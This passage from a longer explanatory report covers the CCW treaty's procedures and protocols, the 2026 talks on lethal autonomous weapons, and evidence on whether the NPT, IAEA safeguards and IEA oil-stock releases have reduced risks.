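A new protocol enters into force six months after 20 states have accepted it. In a war, states that have accepted it must apply it to one another, but they need not apply it to an enemy that has not accepted it unless that enemy agrees to apply it too. A state can leave the protocol by giving a year's notice, but if it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the war is over.

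The amended mines protocol has no inspectors, so its parties submit yearly reports and meet to discuss them. Parties must also prosecute people who wilfully kill or seriously injure civilians by breaking its rules.

### From a proposal to a protocol

Article 8 lets any party propose a protocol on a type of weapon that existing protocols do not cover. The UN Secretary-General then asks the other parties whether they want a conference, and must call one if a majority of at least 18 states agree. With 126 parties, a majority is 64. All states, including those outside the treaty, can participate fully in the conference.

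In practice, the parties have added several steps. A government usually proposes discussing a weapon at an annual meeting or at a review conference, held about every five years. If nobody objects, the parties give a group of experts a mandate to discuss it. Any party can send diplomats, lawyers and military officers to this group. If the group agrees on enough, the parties may give it a negotiating mandate, which requires it to draft a protocol for them to adopt. If they adopt it, each government decides whether to ratify it.

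A discussion mandate can last for years without committing anyone to a treaty. From 2024 to 2026, the group on autonomous weapons had to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", so delegates could agree on wording without deciding whether it would bind them. At the September 2026 preparatory committee, Austria's delegate warned that "another deliberative mandate" would settle nothing and asked for a mandate to negotiate, according to a machine-generated transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*.

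CCW parties make decisions by consensus, so one state's objection can prevent a discussion, a negotiating mandate or the adoption of a finished text. Article 8 does not mention consensus. The rule comes from the parties' practice and from the rules of procedure, which each conference also confirms by consensus. A state that wants to keep its veto can therefore block its removal.

An objection can keep a meeting from formally starting. In November 2023, Russia objected to the participation of observers, and the parties held their entire annual meeting informally and negotiated the outcome behind closed doors, according to *CCW meeting of high contracting parties concludes with lowest common denominator outcomes*, a report by the disarmament campaign group Reaching Critical Will. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes the same thing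 happening a year later. In 2025, the parties to the mines protocol could not agree on an agenda or rules of procedure for their yearly conference, according to the United Nations (2025). Russia says in a United Nations transcript that the rules give non-governmental groups no automatic right to speak.

The argument for consensus is that it keeps the major military powers in the negotiations. If a majority outvoted them, they could refuse to join the protocol, and their armies would go on as before. But this freedom to stay out makes it harder to justify letting them stop others from adopting a protocol. They want the veto partly because a ban can make a weapon look illegitimate even for states that never accepted it.

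### Blinding lasers: a ban before the weapon spread

The 1995 protocol on lasers is the CCW's best-known success, and its scope is narrow. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), it covers laser weapons "specifically designed" to permanently blind unenhanced vision (the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses). It applies even if blinding is only one of the weapon's combat functions. Parties may not use such weapons or transfer them to anyone.

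Armies can still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, even if they blind someone by accident. They can also aim lasers at optical equipment, which could blind a soldier looking through a magnifying sight. Lasers that only dazzle remain legal. The protocol defines blindness as vision worse than 20/200 with both eyes, meaning that a person must be closer than 20 feet to make out what people with normal sight can see at 200 feet. The protocol does not forbid the production of blinding lasers. A draft from January 1995 included the words "produce and" in square brackets, which negotiators use to mark disputed text, but the final version left those words out.

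Doswald-Beck (1996), who worked on the subject as an ICRC lawyer, recounts in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that the preparation took almost a decade. When Sweden and Switzerland raised the issue at a Red Cross conference in 1986, most governments thought blinding lasers were science fiction. The ICRC held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. The participants studied what battlefield lasers would do to the eye and compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to blind soldiers than to kill them. They disagreed about whether existing law already made blinding illegal, but the vast majority favoured a new CCW protocol.

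A campaign against landmines created the opportunity for a protocol on blinding lasers. In 1993, France and other parties asked for a review conference to strengthen the mines protocol, and Sweden insisted that the request leave room for a new protocol. The expert group preparing the conference discussed lasers only at the last two of its four sessions. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a laser protocol and only the United States opposed having one at all. US military lawyers had concluded that intentional blinding was legal, according to Human Rights Watch. France and Britain accepted a ban in principle but feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident would face accusations.

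Two products then made the threat hard to dismiss. In the spring of 1995 the Chinese company Norinco advertised a "Portable Laser Disturber" that could injure the eyes of enemy soldiers. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. Human Rights Watch published details of American laser programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary in July to support a ban. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference, the Pentagon announced that it would also support a ban, but insisted on its right to use lasers for targeting and range-finding.

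The chair of the negotiations set aside only four half-days for lasers. On 3 October a few of the most concerned states settled the disputed wording among themselves and presented it to the others as the only possible version. The conference adopted the protocol by consensus ten days later, according to the United Nations' *Final Report of the Review Conference*. The protocol entered into force on 30 July 1998. An ICRC press release, reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), calls it the first ban on a weapon before its deployment since states outlawed exploding bullets in 1868.

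States could agree because no army yet depended on blinding lasers, and the wording still allowed the lasers that armies already relied on. Blinding lasers would also have been cheap and easy to carry. *Precedent for Preemption* (Human Rights Watch, 2015), which uses the case as a model for banning autonomous weapons, reports that experts at the ICRC's 1991 meeting expected rich countries to keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, Crootof (2015) objects that the paper overlooks crucial distinctions between blinding lasers and autonomous weapons. One difference is that a blinding laser is a single kind of device, while designers can add autonomy to drones, missiles, ships and much else.

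### Landmines: weak rules and a rival treaty

Landmines were much harder to agree on, because many armies already had them in stock and relied on them to defend borders and bases. Campaigners wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person comes near or steps on them. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), the 1995 conference completed only one of its two main tasks, the one on lasers. The parties needed two more sessions before they adopted the amended mines protocol by consensus on 3 May 1996.

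The amended protocol restricts anti-personnel mines but does not ban them. Every mine must give a metal detector at least as strong a signal as 8 grams of iron. Outside fenced, marked and guarded areas, armies may lay only mines that destroy themselves. At most 10% of these may fail to do so within 30 days, and at most one in 1,000 may still work after 120 days. States could postpone some of the technical requirements for nine years.

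Governments that wanted a ban negotiated one outside the CCW rather than wait for its next review conference. In October 1996, at the end of a meeting in Ottawa, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited states to return within about a year to sign a treaty. Austria prepared a draft, and governments negotiated the final text in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States asked for changes, including an exception for Korea, but could not win enough support and had no veto. That December, 122 governments signed the Ottawa treaty, which bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines.

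The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan stayed out of the Ottawa treaty but eventually joined the amended CCW protocol, so the protocol's weaker rules applied to large armies that the treaty did not bind. Later CCW talks on other mines, mainly anti-vehicle mines, produced no new rules. According to a United Nations summary record, Austria's delegate told the 2006 review conference that it had failed to agree "after five years of intensive work".

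### Cluster munitions: a draft that failed from the other side

A cluster munition scatters dozens or hundreds of small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill people years later. At the CCW's 2006 review conference, a group of states asked for a mandate to negotiate on these weapons. The parties could agree only on further discussion, so Norway invited willing governments to negotiate elsewhere. They adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions in Dublin in May 2008 and began signing it that December. It bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of nearly all such weapons. The treaty operates separately from the CCW, with a work plan and budget approved by its own parties and a trust fund for its staff, according to the CCM Implementation Support Unit's *2025 Annual Report* (2026).

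CCW states belatedly began negotiating their own rules on cluster munitions. By 2011 they had a draft protocol that would have banned those made before 1980 and allowed newer ones that met certain technical conditions. States would have had up to 12 years to comply with some restrictions. The United States supported the draft, arguing that it would cover the countries that held most of the world's stocks but would not join the 2008 treaty.

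About 50 states rejected the draft because they thought it would make newer cluster munitions look acceptable soon after the 2008 treaty had banned them. The review conference ended without a protocol on 25 November, in the session covered by the United Nations' *Summary record of the 6th meeting* (2011). The reluctant military powers had earlier used the need for consensus to keep the landmine rules weak. Supporters of a strong ban now used it to block a weak protocol on cluster munitions, which left those powers with no specific rules on these weapons at all.

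### Who does the research?

The CCW has no research staff, so it gets its evidence from governments, research institutes, the ICRC and campaigners. Governments submit working papers, which usually set out a position or propose wording. The 2025 annual meeting received 19, including one from the ICRC and one on behalf of 44 states, according to its United Nations report.

Research institutes often present their work at side events, outside the formal negotiations. In March 2026 SIPRI briefed the expert group on autonomous weapons about how governments buy military AI, according to UNODA. SIPRI argues that a buyer can specify how people will control a system and have lawyers review it before the army receives it. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, held several side events, including one with investors.

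The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), an autonomous body within the UN, took a more practical approach by writing a compendium of realistic scenarios in which armed forces might use autonomous weapons. The scenarios cover land, sea and air, in both wars between states and civil wars. Each comes with questions about international humanitarian law, the law that limits how wars are fought. UNIDIR previewed the material in March as part of a field manual. It then held four workshops for delegates from 31 August to 3 September, each lasting an hour and a half before the day's formal talks.

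A scenario can expose a disagreement that general wording hides. For example, two governments may both accept that people must control a weapon but disagree about whether a commander has enough control over a drone that loses its radio link. The workshops were held too late, in the last week of the group's three-year mandate, after the chair had circulated a draft of the final report on 7 July. Delegates could have learned a lot from the scenarios, but most already had instructions from their capitals. The ICRC's meetings on lasers had more influence partly because they ended more than two years before the CCW took up the subject.

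### Unpaid bills and a 31-minute meeting

The parties pay for CCW meetings separately from the UN's regular budget, and late payments can stop the work. In 2017 the expert group on autonomous weapons had to cancel its first session, planned for August, for lack of money and did not meet until November.

The UN has little cash to cover late payments by CCW parties. The United Nations (2026) reported that member states owed its regular budget a record $1.57 billion at the end of 2025, after the lowest collections in seven years. Payments to the UN recovered in 2026, but the CCW has had its own financial problems for years. In 2024 its parties agreed to keep monitoring the treaty's finances.

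The annual meeting of November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Varella's *Report of the CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties* (2025). Delegates adopted the decisions needed for the next year's meetings and did not discuss the working papers. The meeting was limited to one day because the Non-Aligned Movement made that its condition for providing a chair, not because of the cash shortage.

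Varella links the difficulty of finding chairs to the procedural disputes of earlier years. The problem continued after the meeting, when the Eastern European group gave up its turn to nominate a president for the 2026 review conference and the Non-Aligned Movement could not find a candidate. The Western group nominated Switzerland's disarmament ambassador in June, five months before the conference opened.

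## What has the CCW agreed on autonomous weapons?

The CCW's parties have agreed on what a lethal autonomous weapon is and on principles for its use, but not on any binding rule. Their expert group adopted the text setting out this agreement by consensus on 4 September 2026. In November the treaty's review conference gave the group two more years to draft an instrument and left open whether it will be binding.

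### From first talks to an agreed text

Governments first discussed autonomous weapons in the CCW at an informal meeting in May 2014. The 2016 review conference set up the Group of Governmental Experts, which has met every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles. They affirm that international humanitarian law applies to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them, but they set no specific limits.

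In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "elements of an instrument". *Advocating for a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons systems*, published in Ethik und Militär, dismissed this mandate as weak. The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft known as the rolling text in 2024 and revised it as positions converged. Liu (2025), in *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, still doubted that the group would settle its differences over the definition and human control.

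The agreement took 30 days of formal meetings over three years. On the last afternoon, the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting continue past its deadline, according to a United Nations transcript. Delegates returned at 7.30 that evening. They reached agreement on Saturday, a day after the official end date, according to an AFP report in The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

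### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The definition is in paragraph 25 of the group's final report, which EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes and analyses. Delegates call it a "characterisation" because they reserved the right to change it. A system has to meet four conditions:

- It is a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". A missile and a distant computer that guides it can therefore form one system.
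- It is capable of identifying, selecting and engaging a target.
- It can do so in a way that kills people.
- It needs no intervention by a human operator to do it.

Hours before the group adopted the text, the chair stated for the record that only a system's capability determines whether it is an autonomous weapon. He said the group had considered and rejected proposals based on the system's main function or the purpose of its design. On his reading, a manufacturer can't avoid the label by showing that it built a drone mainly for remote control, and a drone that could kill people is still an autonomous weapon when an army uses it only against empty vehicles.

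The hardest question was how much a person can decide in advance before the weapon stops being autonomous. A weapon is autonomous if personnel tell it to look for a type of target, such as enemy tanks, and it then chooses which tank to hit. It isn't autonomous if they have already picked out a specific target or a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation, which was the chair's example. The definition also excludes software that only recommends targets to an officer, as SIPRI noted of an earlier draft.

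In the EJIL: Talk! analysis, the international lawyer Aurel Sari says he thinks "operating together" is too loose. Earlier drafts required components to be "functionally integrated", which would have excluded a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The chair said the new wording meant the same thing, but Sari doubts it because almost any sensor in a modern network might at some point supply the data for an attack. States might then have to carry out a legal review of equipment that nobody thinks of as a weapon. Such broad wording would matter a great deal in a treaty, but for now the text leaves room to exclude some systems later.

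### What the principles require

The rest of the agreed text covers the law, human control, risk reduction and accountability. Much of it comes from the December 2025 draft, the *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

The CCW starts from the position that existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. The December draft prohibited the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot comply with the law for some other reason. It also prohibited the use of any autonomous weapon whose effects nobody could anticipate and limit as the law requires. It left other autonomous weapons legal, subject to rules on how armies use them. France told the preparatory committee for the review conference that the final report keeps this division between prohibition and regulation.

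These prohibitions add little to existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. The wording on effects is more useful because it draws attention to the problem that a commander may not know when or where an autonomous weapon will strike.

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Delegates describing the final version speak simply of control and human judgement, which Italy's delegate said a person can exercise "directly or indirectly". Türkiye put on record that it does not read this as requiring constant direct control or setting a new legal standard. An army could probably accept the principle without changing how it operates.

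States should start reducing risks before they deploy the weapon by reviewing its legality, testing it in realistic conditions, training the people who use it, and reducing both bias in the data and operators' tendency to trust a machine too readily. People remain responsible if something goes wrong, because a state cannot transfer responsibility to a machine. The December draft also required states to have effective procedures for investigating possible violations.

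None of this creates a new legal duty. Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty with detailed rules on targeting. It said it accepted the word "must" in the text only as a description of a state's existing obligations. France reminded other delegations that they had no mandate to negotiate a treaty.

### What disappeared at the end

The most obvious cut came on 3 September, a day before the deadline, when the chair removed a paragraph that, in the December draft, said states "shall refrain" from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-generated transcript, he explains that some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. But "should" might have weakened existing obligations, so he left the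 subject for possible later negotiations.

Austria and Brazil regretted the deletion but did not block the text. Switzerland called the revised draft a minimum and warned that further cuts could endanger the whole package. More cuts followed, judging by a United Nations transcript of what delegates told the preparatory committee the next week.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Outcome in September 2026 |
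|---|---|---|
| Making and transferring unlawful systems | States "shall refrain", except for training and countermeasures | Chair removed the paragraph |
| Changes a weapon makes to its own mission | No significant change without a human | Missing, according to France |
| Later modifications to a weapon | States should review significant ones | No agreement, according to France and the United States |
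| Ethics | States should ensure due regard for ethical considerations | Missing, according to Panama |
| Knowledge of the weapon | States should ensure that personnel understand it | States should ensure that people can understand it |
| New technology | Humanitarian law applies "regardless of the technology used" | Chair removed the reference to technology |

The limit on a weapon changing its own mission apparently stayed in the text until the last night. The chair was still adjusting the wording on 3 September, and the next afternoon Türkiye thought it necessary to explain how it interpreted the paragraph on mission parameters. A week later France listed the limit among the missing elements.

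This cut matters more than the one on technology, which was mostly legal tidying. A weapon that can widen its search area or add a type of target after launch is much harder for a commander to predict, and so is one whose software changes after its legal review, which is common with machine learning.

Austria told the committee that "a few delegations" had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, but did not name the delegations. The United States said the group had run out of time on these subjects. Both accounts may be right, since a major objection raised on the last day leaves little time to answer it.

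Outside reactions were mixed. Morales's *Robots asesinos sin líneas rojas* (2026) says the UN defined the weapons but weakened control over them. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean magazine 한겨레21, similarly criticises the loss of wording on human control. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argues that the report understates the progress states had made but is still a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

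### The wording applied to a loitering munition

A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), also by Sari, describes the Harpy, an Israeli model that attacks radars. A crew can launch it without knowing where any radar is. It searches for radar signals, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems and dives onto a match. If the radar stops transmitting, the Harpy breaks off the attack.

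The Harpy fits the definition when used this way. Its designers and operators decide that hostile radars are legitimate targets, but the Harpy selects which radar to attack, and the explosion can kill the radar's crew.

The answer is less clear if the crew sends the Harpy against an air-defence brigade they have already located. The brigade is a particular formation, so on the chair's reading it could count as a specific group of targets, and the Harpy would fall outside the definition. But if the brigade has a dozen radars spread over 40 kilometres, the Harpy still chooses which one to destroy. Its capability, which is supposed to decide whether the definition covers it, has not changed. A government that wanted to avoid future rules could describe its targets as one large group.

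Being autonomous does not make the weapon illegal, but a commander must still expect the attack to comply with humanitarian law, including the rule that civilian harm may not be excessive compared with the military advantage. The Harpy detects a radar's signal but not the apartment block next to it, so a one-hour search over empty desert would be much easier to justify than a long search over a city. The December draft listed the limits a commander could set for this purpose on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks.

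Lawyers disagree about whether such limits are enough. As Sari describes the Red Cross's view, the attack begins when a person activates the weapon, and that person must be satisfied then that every possible strike would be lawful. Sari objects that the law requires attackers to verify the specific object they are about to hit, and nobody knows at launch which object that will be. The machine must therefore do some of the checking later.

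Sari sees three ways to fill the gap. The weapon could refer the decision to a human before striking, which takes time. It could assess the risk to civilians itself, which current systems cannot do well enough. Or it could abort the attack whenever civilians or their property might be at risk, which would make it less useful in war.

The Harpy shows that the Red Cross's test is more workable than Sari suggests. Over desert or open sea, a commander may be able to rule out civilian harm in advance, so little would depend on the machine's assessment. Over a town, the commander could not do this and would have to use something else. Sari's third option would not help there, because a weapon that senses only radar signals cannot detect nearby civilians. His objection is stronger for weapons that recognise targets by their appearance, such as Rafael's SPICE-250 bomb, because a vehicle may match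 the stored pattern without being military.

### What governments want

The UN General Assembly has voted several times, by large majorities, for action on autonomous weapons. It adopted its first resolution on the subject in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and a second a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. In November 2025 the Assembly's disarmament committee backed another by 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions. Russia voted against all three, while the United States supported the first two and opposed the third. The resolutions do not bind states, but the votes show that few governments openly oppose action on these weapons.

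Support for a binding treaty is narrower. In September 2025, Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the rolling text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). A year later, more than 70 states held that view, 66 of them CCW parties (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Halfway through the November conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

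Russia told the preparatory committee that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. In its view, humanitarian law already covers these weapons, each state should decide how to keep them under human control, and the weapons could reduce harm to civilians. A precise autonomous weapon might kill fewer civilians than an artillery barrage, but that is an argument for allowing some of these weapons, which the two-part approach already does.

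The United States was more positive about the September text and wanted the group to work out in more detail how existing law applies. It asked for a mandate of several years, more meetings each year and subgroups on legal and technical questions. It also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about their practice. A longer mandate would allow better drafting, but armies could build and deploy many more weapons before any rule took effect.

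India likewise asked for more time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising new technology. Türkiye said the group's work should not become a step towards a binding treaty or require anyone to share source code or training data. Both countries have growing drone industries, which gives them commercial as well as military reasons for caution.

China's position is less clear. It told the committee that it supports developing rules within the CCW and wants a mandate that all parties can accept. But in earlier working papers it had proposed banning only weapons that combine several extreme features, such as full autonomy and no way for a human to stop them. Such a ban would cover few weapons that any army is likely to want.

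European states disagree mainly about how hard to push for binding rules. Austria wants a binding protocol and fears that without one each country will interpret the law in its own way. Switzerland also wants binding rules, but would accept a combination of legal and political commitments. France said a mandate to negotiate was possible, but that it would work with others on one that everybody could accept. Britain stressed the need for broad support and for keeping military and technical experts involved.

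In the Belén Communiqué of 2023, Peru and other Latin American states called for a binding treaty. Peru's ambassador chaired the committee that handled autonomous weapons at the review conference, so he had to look for wording that opponents of a treaty could also accept.

In a working paper for the group's last session, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) recommended two rules that are not in the September text: a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, and a rule limiting the others to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. The Harpy would remain legal under these rules, but a drone that searches for individual soldiers would not. The distinction is sensible because a soldier who is surrendering or badly wounded is no longer a lawful target, and a sensor can easily miss that. A tank's legal status changes much less often. After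 the November conference, the ICRC appealed for the ban again in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026).

### The November 2026 decision

The review conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led a push to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, but it failed on the final day. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, attributes the failure to Russian objections. *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), from the legal news service JURIST, attributes it to both Russia and the United States.

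The parties instead told the expert group "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument. The group has until 2028 and will recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Its next sessions are in March and August 2027.

Journalists and lawyers described the decision differently. An AFP report in The New Indian Express, *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), presents it as an opening for a pact, while Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, presents it as the least that delegates could agree on.

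The new mandate is a modest advance on the previous one, because the group now has to write an instrument instead of collecting elements for one. Delegates can no longer set aside a disputed paragraph, as the chair did in September, by saying it belongs in a later negotiation. But any party can still block the result, and a state that dislikes the draft can offer to accept it only if it is voluntary.

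A dispute over observers kept the conference from completing its other main task, a full review of how the treaty and its existing protocols are working. Russia had warned in September that its acceptance of the rules of procedure depended on how non-governmental groups behaved. The dispute sets back work on subjects unrelated to autonomous weapons, such as mines and incendiary weapons.

### Should the talks leave the CCW?

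The case for negotiating outside the CCW is that deciding by consensus gives a veto to the states with the most to lose from new rules. Supporters of the landmine and cluster munition bans moved their negotiations elsewhere for this reason and had their treaties within about two years. Supporters of new rules on autonomous weapons could do the same, or ask the UN General Assembly to call a conference that decides by majority. The Assembly did this for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

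That result is the main argument for keeping the talks in the CCW. Russia, the United States, China, Israel, India and Türkiye all develop weapons with autonomous functions, and a treaty without them would mostly bind armies that have few such weapons. South Africa wants a mandate to negotiate a treaty, but it cautioned against moving the talks out of the CCW because it feared deeper divisions. Japan and South Korea also want to keep the major powers involved.

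A ban on autonomous weapons may put less stigma on states that stay outside it than the ban on landmines does. Mines are easy to recognise, but a drone under remote control can look exactly like one that chooses its own targets, and an army could switch between the two with a software update. The CCW has no inspections, and without them it would be hard to prove that a state had used the autonomous mode.

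The military powers' participation is only worthwhile if they accept rules that change what they do. So far they have accepted a definition and a text that Türkiye regards as a description of existing law. The text no longer includes the passages that went further, on manufacturing and on weapons that change their own mission. The definition is still valuable, since a treaty negotiated outside the CCW could adopt it, and the major powers would find it awkward to reject words they had approved.

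States can also increase the pressure without leaving the CCW. Under Article 8, a majority of parties, now 65 of 128, can require a conference on a new protocol, and 66 have already declared themselves ready to negotiate. In September, Panama suggested exploring this route and pointed to a joint paper by Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore that mentions it. However, declaring readiness to negotiate is easier than forcing a conference on unwilling partners, and the conference would probably also work by consensus.

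The Arms Trade Treaty is a better model. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the finished text at a UN conference. Supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. China abstained but joined the treaty in 2020. The United States voted in favour and signed, but never ratified it, and Russia did not join.

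States that want binding rules could follow that example by working on the draft in Geneva until 2028 and preparing to take it to New York if a few governments block it. This would preserve the chance of an agreement with the major powers and make a veto less useful to them. But supporters might weaken the draft for two years to satisfy states that then reject it anyway. To avoid that, supporters would need to decide early which provisions they will not give up, starting with the limits they lost in September.

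## Have the three bodies reduced the risks they were set up to deal with?

The IAEA and the NPT have probably made nuclear weapons programmes rarer. The IEA's members have slightly softened some oil shocks by releasing stocks, and the CCW has one narrow ban that seems to have held. Researchers can't observe what would have happened without these bodies, so they have to compare countries or years that also differ in other ways.

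### Does the treaty stop countries from seeking the bomb?

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine have them. According to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, published by the American think tank CSIS, no country has managed to build nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards.

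That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because countries choose whether to join, and those that don't want a bomb have the least reason to stay out. Suppose that 20 out of 100 countries want a bomb, and that 5 of those 20 join the treaty, along with 76 of the other 80. If the treaty has no effect and every country that wants a bomb starts a weapons programme, 5 of the 81 members (6%) will start one, compared with 15 of the 19 non-members (79%). A researcher who only compared the two groups would wrongly conclude that the treaty had cut the risk by more than 90%.

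Some countries also join reluctantly. South Korea was working towards a bomb in the early 1970s and ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 under heavy American pressure. The treaty may have helped hold it back afterwards, or American pressure alone may have been enough to do so.

Fuhrmann and Lupu (2016), in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, tried to correct for this selection problem. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty from its observable characteristics, then compared members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to join. They put the yearly probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 1.14% for members and 6.65% for non-members. Of 13 earlier studies they reviewed, six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

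CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* calls Fuhrmann and Lupu's study the most credible statistical answer so far, but doubts that any statistical method can settle the question. Matching can only account for factors that researchers can observe, and a government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide its intentions. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated, however, that a hidden factor would have to be quite large to reverse their result. The data are also thin. Few countries have sought the bomb, and historians are unsure when some programmes began, so recoding a handful of cases can change a finding.

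Even if the estimate is right, it measures the combined effect of the treaty and everything that comes with it, including export controls and the stigma of breaking a promise. Nobody has isolated how much of that effect is due to the IAEA's inspectors.

In *Compliance*, a chapter of his more recent book *Signing Away the Bomb*, the political scientist Jeffrey Kaplow finds that members are more likely to keep to the treaty when few others have recently broken it. If he is right, an unresolved case such as Iran's makes other members less likely to comply, because it changes what they expect of their neighbours.

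### Does nuclear assistance spread the bomb?

The IAEA also helps countries use nuclear technology, and some of that help could aid a weapons programme. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, compared the agency's technical cooperation projects since the early 1970s with countries' decisions to seek nuclear weapons. Countries that received help related to the nuclear fuel cycle, the chain of steps from mining uranium to handling spent fuel, were significantly more likely to start a weapons programme. Most of the agency's aid goes to other fields, such as medicine and farming, and the finding is not a reason to withhold it.

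The selection problem also applies here, but in the opposite direction. A government that already wants a bomb is likely to ask for fuel-cycle help, so the aid itself may have changed little. Controlling for a country's rivalries and wealth reduces this problem but can't remove it.

Others doubt that the help is of much use for weapons. Hymans (2011) argues that civil nuclear cooperation may often hamper weapons work in developing countries, because contacts abroad give their scientists more freedom to do something else. His main case is Tito's Yugoslavia, which received plenty of foreign help and never built a bomb. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, accepts that a nuclear energy programme increases a country's technical ability but argues that it also attracts scrutiny and makes sanctions more costly. He credits these restraints largely to governments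 that feared proliferation and acted on that fear. Miller and Brown and Kaplow can all be right, because he is writing about power programmes and they are writing about a particular kind of aid. The sensible conclusion is to watch fuel-cycle assistance closely.

### How often do inspectors catch cheats?

*What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?*, published by NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks, offers a more direct way to judge a treaty with inspections. It considers whether inspectors can detect a significant violation, whether they can do so in time, and how others respond.

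The IAEA's record on detecting violations is mixed. Roberts, a critic of the safeguards system, examined several countries that broke the rules and credits the agency with detecting the violation in only one, North Korea. In 1992 the agency's samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium more than once, although it had admitted to doing so only once. Inspectors missed Iraq's secret programme before 1991, and an exile group publicly revealed Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in 2002.

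The IAEA openly reports the limits of what it can verify. For 2024 it assessed 137 states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. It concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use in 75 of them. For 61 others it could reach that conclusion only about declared material, because it was still looking for signs of undeclared work. This does not mean that the IAEA accuses those states of anything, but undeclared work there could go undetected, as it did in Iraq.

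Peh and Park (2026) argue in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* that the IAEA should be judged on whether it finds violations and reports them credibly. They think critics apply the wrong test, since the agency has no power to stop a state. By their standard North Korea was a success, because the inspectors' evidence helped bring about the freeze on its plutonium programme.

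They are right about what the IAEA can fairly be held responsible for, but their case study ends in 2003 and so omits North Korea's 2006 nuclear test. Governments fund detection in the hope of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. An agency can do its job well while the wider system fails, so a government deciding whether to rely on that system needs to know how both have performed.

### What do stock releases do to oil prices?

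Economists who study the IEA face a similar difficulty because governments release oil when prices are already high or about to rise. A simple comparison would therefore make releases look harmful.

Price movements on the day of an announcement are hard to interpret too. On 17 January 1991, when IEA members activated their first joint release, oil fell by about a third, from $32 to $21 a barrel. But the US-led coalition had begun bombing Iraq hours earlier, and traders had learned that Saudi oilfields were safe. After members announced a release in June 2011, during the war in Libya, the price fell by about 6% but recovered within roughly two weeks. On 1 March 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, members announced a release and the price rose by about 7%, perhaps because traders had hoped for a larger release or took it as a sign of how serious the situation was.

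Models give a better idea of how much releasing oil from reserves lowers prices. The US Treasury estimated in July 2022 that the American and allied releases that year had lowered US petrol prices by 17 to 42 cents a gallon, or about 3–8% of the $5 peak. The Treasury was judging its own government's policy, but Kilian and Zhou (2020) also found modest effects when they modelled earlier releases from the American reserve.

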